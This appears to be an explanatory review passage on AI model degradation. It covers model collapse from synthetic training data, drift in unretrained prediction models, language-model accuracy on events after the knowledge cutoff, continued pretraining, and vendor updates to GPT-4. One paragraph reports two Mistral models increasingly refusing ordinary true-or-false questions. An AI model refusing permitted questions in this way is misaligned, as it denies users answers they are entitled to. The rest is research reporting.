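
A stronger model is not always a better checker. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) found that Llama 2 was better than the newer Llama 3 at choosing among texts written by Llama 2. Some methods try to preserve variety directly. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) uses an entropy measure to select training images and reports better images and less collapse.

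Real data may still be the better use of a limited budget. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) compared ways of adding training examples in physics and mathematics. Adding a new real question generally helped more than adding another generated answer to an old one. Questions that a model generated from the existing ones seemed to help, but only because they increased the total number of examples. When the totals were equal, extra answers to the original questions helped more. The comparison covers one round of training, so it doesn't show how the benefit would change over generations.

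### What developers' real training sets contain

The results above rest on different assumptions about the data.

| Work | Earlier data | Size of training set | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Discarded, or a tenth of the original kept | Constant | None |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | All kept | Grows each generation | None |
| Kazdan and colleagues | All kept, but only a sample used | Constant | None |
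| Dohmatob and colleagues | A fixed mix of real and synthetic | Grows without limit | None |
| Yi and colleagues | Replaced by checked output | Constant or growing | Yes |

Companies' practice is closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. Older web text remains available after a model is trained, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that leading AI companies already hold large collections from before machine-written text became common. Training sets have also grown. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. People also keep writing new text, which the experiments by Shumailov and colleagues and by Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave out. If people add enough of it, rare facts can return to the training data after a model has lost them.

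The share of machine-written text in these sets is harder to establish. Schaeffer and colleagues believe the share of human text is falling, but not that it will necessarily approach zero. They cite a 2024 estimate by OpenAI's chief executive that ChatGPT produced about a thousandth as many words a day as all of humanity. That estimate is of little use for judging training data, because much of what ChatGPT writes, like much of what people say, stays in private conversations. Developers' own descriptions are incomplete. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) lists training data only for those prominent language models whose developers state their sources.

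That paper also points out that models increasingly learn from one another's output, while most experiments follow a single series of models, each trained on the output of the one before. A weaker model may benefit from training on a stronger one's text, as the TinyStories models did. But if many models learn from the same few sources, they may all lose the same rare cases.

Language models have continued to improve as machine-written text has spread, which is evidence against a rapid general collapse. It is weaker evidence against a loss of accuracy on rare cases, because larger models and better training could hide that loss. A developer could test for it by training one model on text collected before 2022 and another of the same design on an equal amount collected later, then asking both about older facts that few people have written about.

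## Prediction models left unchanged while the world changes

The error rate of a prediction model that nobody retrains can rise over time because the world changes while the model stays the same. These errors differ from the mistakes a model picks up by learning from another model's output.

An unchanged model's error rate can rise when the mix of cases it receives changes. Suppose a model misjudges 2 per cent of routine cases and 20 per cent of unusual ones. If 10 per cent of all cases are unusual, its error rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 per cent. If the unusual share grows to 40 per cent, the error rate rises to 9.2 per cent, although the model is as accurate as before on each kind of case.

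In other cases, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. A model may have learned that each patient in a clinic's queue adds 10 minutes to the wait, so it predicts a 40-minute wait when four are queuing. If the clinic then buys a second scanner that halves the wait to 20 minutes, the model still predicts 40. Training it on more data from before the purchase would not have prevented this error.

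How fast the error grows depends on how the world changes. Suppose a new model has an average squared error of 4, and the true value for a given input then moves by one unit a year. If it always moves in the same direction, the error after t years is 4 + t². If it moves up or down at random, the expected error is 4 + t. After four years, that is 20 in the first case and 8 in the second. Old mistakes don't cause new ones in either case, so the growth does not come from compounding.

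### Comparing models of different ages

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested how common such a decline is. The researchers used 32 data sets, each covering several years: temperature and humidity in Basel, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 shares. They trained four kinds of model on each data set, for a total of 128 combinations. The models were a linear regression, a neural network and two that combine many decision trees (a random forest and gradient boosting).

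Vela and colleagues then simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, a model learned from one year of data ending on a random date and made predictions for a period starting a random number of days later. They divided the model's mean squared error in that later period by its mean squared error when new, so a result of 2 means that the error had doubled.

They reported degradation in 91 per cent of the combinations, or about 116 of the 128. This figure is hard to interpret because they gave no minimum increase that counts as degradation. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a model accurate as long as its squared error is less than double the original, but they don't say that they used this limit for the count. They also regarded a model as degrading if its errors became more variable while the typical error stayed low. The 91 per cent may therefore combine slight declines with complete failures.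 Vela and colleagues described several patterns without reporting how common each was:

- **Gradual decline.** The error grew no faster than in a straight line, and sometimes shrank again.
- **Sudden decline.** A neural network predicted the weather accurately for a year before its error rose sharply.
- **Widening spread.** The gap between the best and worst results grew, so a reasonable median error could hide some very poor predictions.
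- **Yearly cycles.** Errors in predicting flight and patient delays rose and fell over the year, even though the original data showed no visible seasons.

Some models lost little accuracy over time. A linear regression trained on the same weather data as the failing neural network kept almost the same error for several years, and so did a model of patient traffic, despite a downward trend in the patient data.

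Vela and colleagues concluded that ageing is separate from changes in the data and that its true causes lie in the models, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. A fixed model's average error can change only if the inputs change or their relation to the outcomes does. Choosing training dates at random does not remove such changes, because a model tested two years after training is always tested on data that are two years newer. The researchers excluded data sets in which the predicted quantity jumped abruptly, but its relation to the inputs could still have changed gradually in the remaining ones.

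The choice of model affects how much a change in the world increases prediction errors. A random forest, for instance, averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a share price higher than any in that data. If the price climbs slowly past that level, the model's error suddenly starts to grow.

*AI Gone Astray* (2022) used hospital records to recreate commercial approaches to predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Only some of the models declined. In the most notable case, a model's score fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. The score is the chance that the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

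### Language models and later text

A language model normally has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. *Mind the Gap* (2021) argued that researchers should test language models on text from after their training period, since people use them on such text in practice. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on historical Polish language models, summarises *Mind the Gap* as showing that models do worse on this later text and that making them larger does not solve the problem.

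If a fixed model scores worse on questions from 2024 than on questions from 2020, the later questions may be harder. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) avoided this problem by keeping the test period fixed and comparing models trained on data from different periods.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, used the same idea on a larger scale. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three large collections of web text, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. They compared each model's error on a given year's text with the error of the model trained on that year. The extra error grew smoothly with the gap between the training year and the year of the text. It grew faster on later text than on earlier text, which is unfortunate because people use models only on later text.

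Part of this shift comes from how the text was collected. The mix of topics changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, began to cover many more websites. Machine-written text became more common after 2022, but most of the trends began well before then.

A model that gets worse at predicting text does not necessarily answer more questions wrongly, so Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, tested eight models on 31,510 questions about daily news from January 2020 to December 2024. GPT-4, which was one of the eight, and the newer GPT-4o wrote the questions from news articles. Average accuracy fell from 64.7 to 50.7 per cent on true-or-false questions and from 58.3 to 51.7 per cent on multiple-choice questions with four options.

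The decline should have become steeper after each model's cutoff if missing knowledge caused it. The table shows the average yearly change in accuracy, as a percentage of the previous year's accuracy, for the five models with known cutoffs.

| Model | Cutoff | True/false, before | True/false, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | −4.8 | −12.4 | −6.3 | −11.8 |
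| GPT-4 | April 2023 | −5.8 | −2.0 | −4.2 | −18.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | −4.3 | −3.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | −2.0 | −6.5 | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | −1.4 | −3.7 | −4.5 | −4.1 |

The decline was steeper after the cutoff in only six of the ten comparisons, and the period after the cutoff was less than a year for two of the models. Dai and colleagues suggest that models also learn less about the months just before their cutoff because the training data contain little about those months.

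Refusals exaggerated the fall in accuracy on true-or-false questions. Two models from the company Mistral increasingly declined to answer, which counted as a wrong answer. Average accuracy across all eight models was 11.9 percentage points lower for 2024 than for 2020, but without those two models the difference was 9.5 points.

Most of the models also did worse on later questions even when they could read the article that contained the answer. Dai and colleagues took this as a sign that the models' understanding of language was out of date, but the study's design does not rule out the possibility that the later questions were harder.

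The decline can disappear when the questions are written differently. *Test of Time* (2025) found no decline after the cutoff in eight leading models over 26 months, using questions that a language model wrote about scientific papers. Accuracy did decline when the models had to fill in words removed from the same papers. Rewording programming problems without changing their solutions also removed a decline that earlier work had reported. One explanation is that the models had seen the older texts and problems in training, which raised their scores on that material. The drop after the cutoff would then reflect the loss of that advantage rather than a loss of skill. This explanation fits programming better than news, where a model cannot know about events after its cutoff however the question is worded.

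According to *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), newer models were more capable on a test called FreshBench but often declined faster on questions about the future. Dai and colleagues consider the test too small and too short to measure trends reliably.

Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of the more recent GPT-5.6. Both did worse on later material when predicting which papers a scientific article would cite, but better when answering questions about news. The news questions ended in 2020, years before GPT-5.6 came out, so the improvement is not evidence about how the model ages. It does show that a score can depend heavily on the dates of the questions. Across 19 open models and 12 data sets, predicting a model's next yearly score from its latest one, rather than from the average of all its earlier scores, reduced the average error by about a third.

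### Updating a model or letting it look things up

A model can look up current information without retraining. For each question about an event, Dai and colleagues gave models five related news articles published before it happened. More recent articles generally improved the answers, but accuracy still declined over time. Llama 3 sometimes did worse with outdated articles, from before its own knowledge cutoff, than with none.

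The simplest way to retrain a model is to continue training it on new text, but this can make it forget older material. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the first of 114 monthly collections of web pages from 2013 to 2024, then updated it on each of the others in turn. The next table shows how much higher its perplexity was than that of a model trained on all the months together, so lower values are better. Except in the first row, the test text dates from about the same time as the model's latest update.

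| Test text | Updated on new text only | Updated on half new, half old text | Retrained every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from earlier months | +8.5% | +0.7% | −0.3% |
| Web pages from the latest month | −1.1% | +0.7% | +3.8% |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | +4.6% | +6.7% | +5.8% |
| Manual for PyTorch (released 2016) | −0.2% | +3.3% | +5.9% |
| Mathematics questions | +3.0% | −0.8% | −2.8% |
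| Manual for NumPy (released 1995) | +7.3% | +3.9% | +0.8% |

Mixing in old text prevented most of the forgetting on general web pages. On those pages, the updated model came close to the models retrained from scratch and needed 2.6 times less computing. But old text made the model worse on programming questions and on PyTorch, a programming library that did not exist when the earliest pages were written. Retraining every two years had a similar disadvantage on PyTorch, partly because the latest retrained model could be almost two years old.

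The best mixture of old and new data depends on how quickly the facts change. Suppose a quantity moves steadily by one unit a year, and a model predicts it from the average of the last w years. That average is w/2 years out of date, which adds w²/4 to the squared error. If noise in the data adds another 4/w, the total is smallest when w = 2. If the quantity moves by an eighth of a unit a year instead, the total is smallest when w = 8. Old data help with mathematics, which changes slowly, but increase errors where the facts change quickly.

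More recent results are encouraging but uneven. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models further on educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff, then tested them on the news questions from Dai and colleagues. Five of the six improved on events after their original cutoff, and their advantage over the original models was larger for more recent events. The same five also improved on older events, probably because new web collections include many old pages. The smallest Llama model got slightly worse on both, but only by about as much as results can vary between repeats of the same training.

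Many individual answers changed in ways the averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about later events, the model that gained most, OLMo 2 7B, changed 25.3 per cent of its answers from wrong to right and 13.1 per cent from right to wrong. For the smallest Llama model, the figures were 10.7 and 11.8 per cent. Much of this may be guesswork, since a model that guessed at random both times would change a quarter of its answers from wrong to right and another quarter from right to wrong. Öncel and colleagues reported the best of two to nine training settings for each model, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than a developer could expect.

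Retraining also carries practical risks. Vela and colleagues note that the result can depend on the random numbers used in training and that someone must keep supplying correct answers for recent cases. For such reasons, hospitals and other high-risk users have often avoided automatic retraining.

### When the vendor changes the model

An online service's answers may get worse for the opposite reason, because the company changes the model while the questions stay the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). In the first version of the paper, they asked each model whether 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, while that of the older GPT-3.5 rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent.

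Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. They tested the models on 500 non-prime numbers with no prime factors below 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always labelled these numbers prime, while the June version almost always labelled them non-prime. On an equal mix of primes and non-primes, each version would have scored close to 50 per cent.

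Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that OpenAI's updates had changed the model's behaviour, and that the study gave no evidence of lost ability. In their view, a model gets its abilities from its long initial training, which companies do not repeat, while later and cheaper training changes how it responds. Their test shows that when every question has the same correct answer, the results cannot distinguish a loss of ability from a change in which answer the model tends to guess, but it does not prove that GPT-4 had lost nothing. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou himself said it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

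The same distinction applies to programming. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the code worked without the marks. But software that ran GPT-4's answers directly would have failed, whether or not the model could still program. OpenAI let developers avoid such surprises by continuing to use the version of a model from a particular date, but only for a few months.
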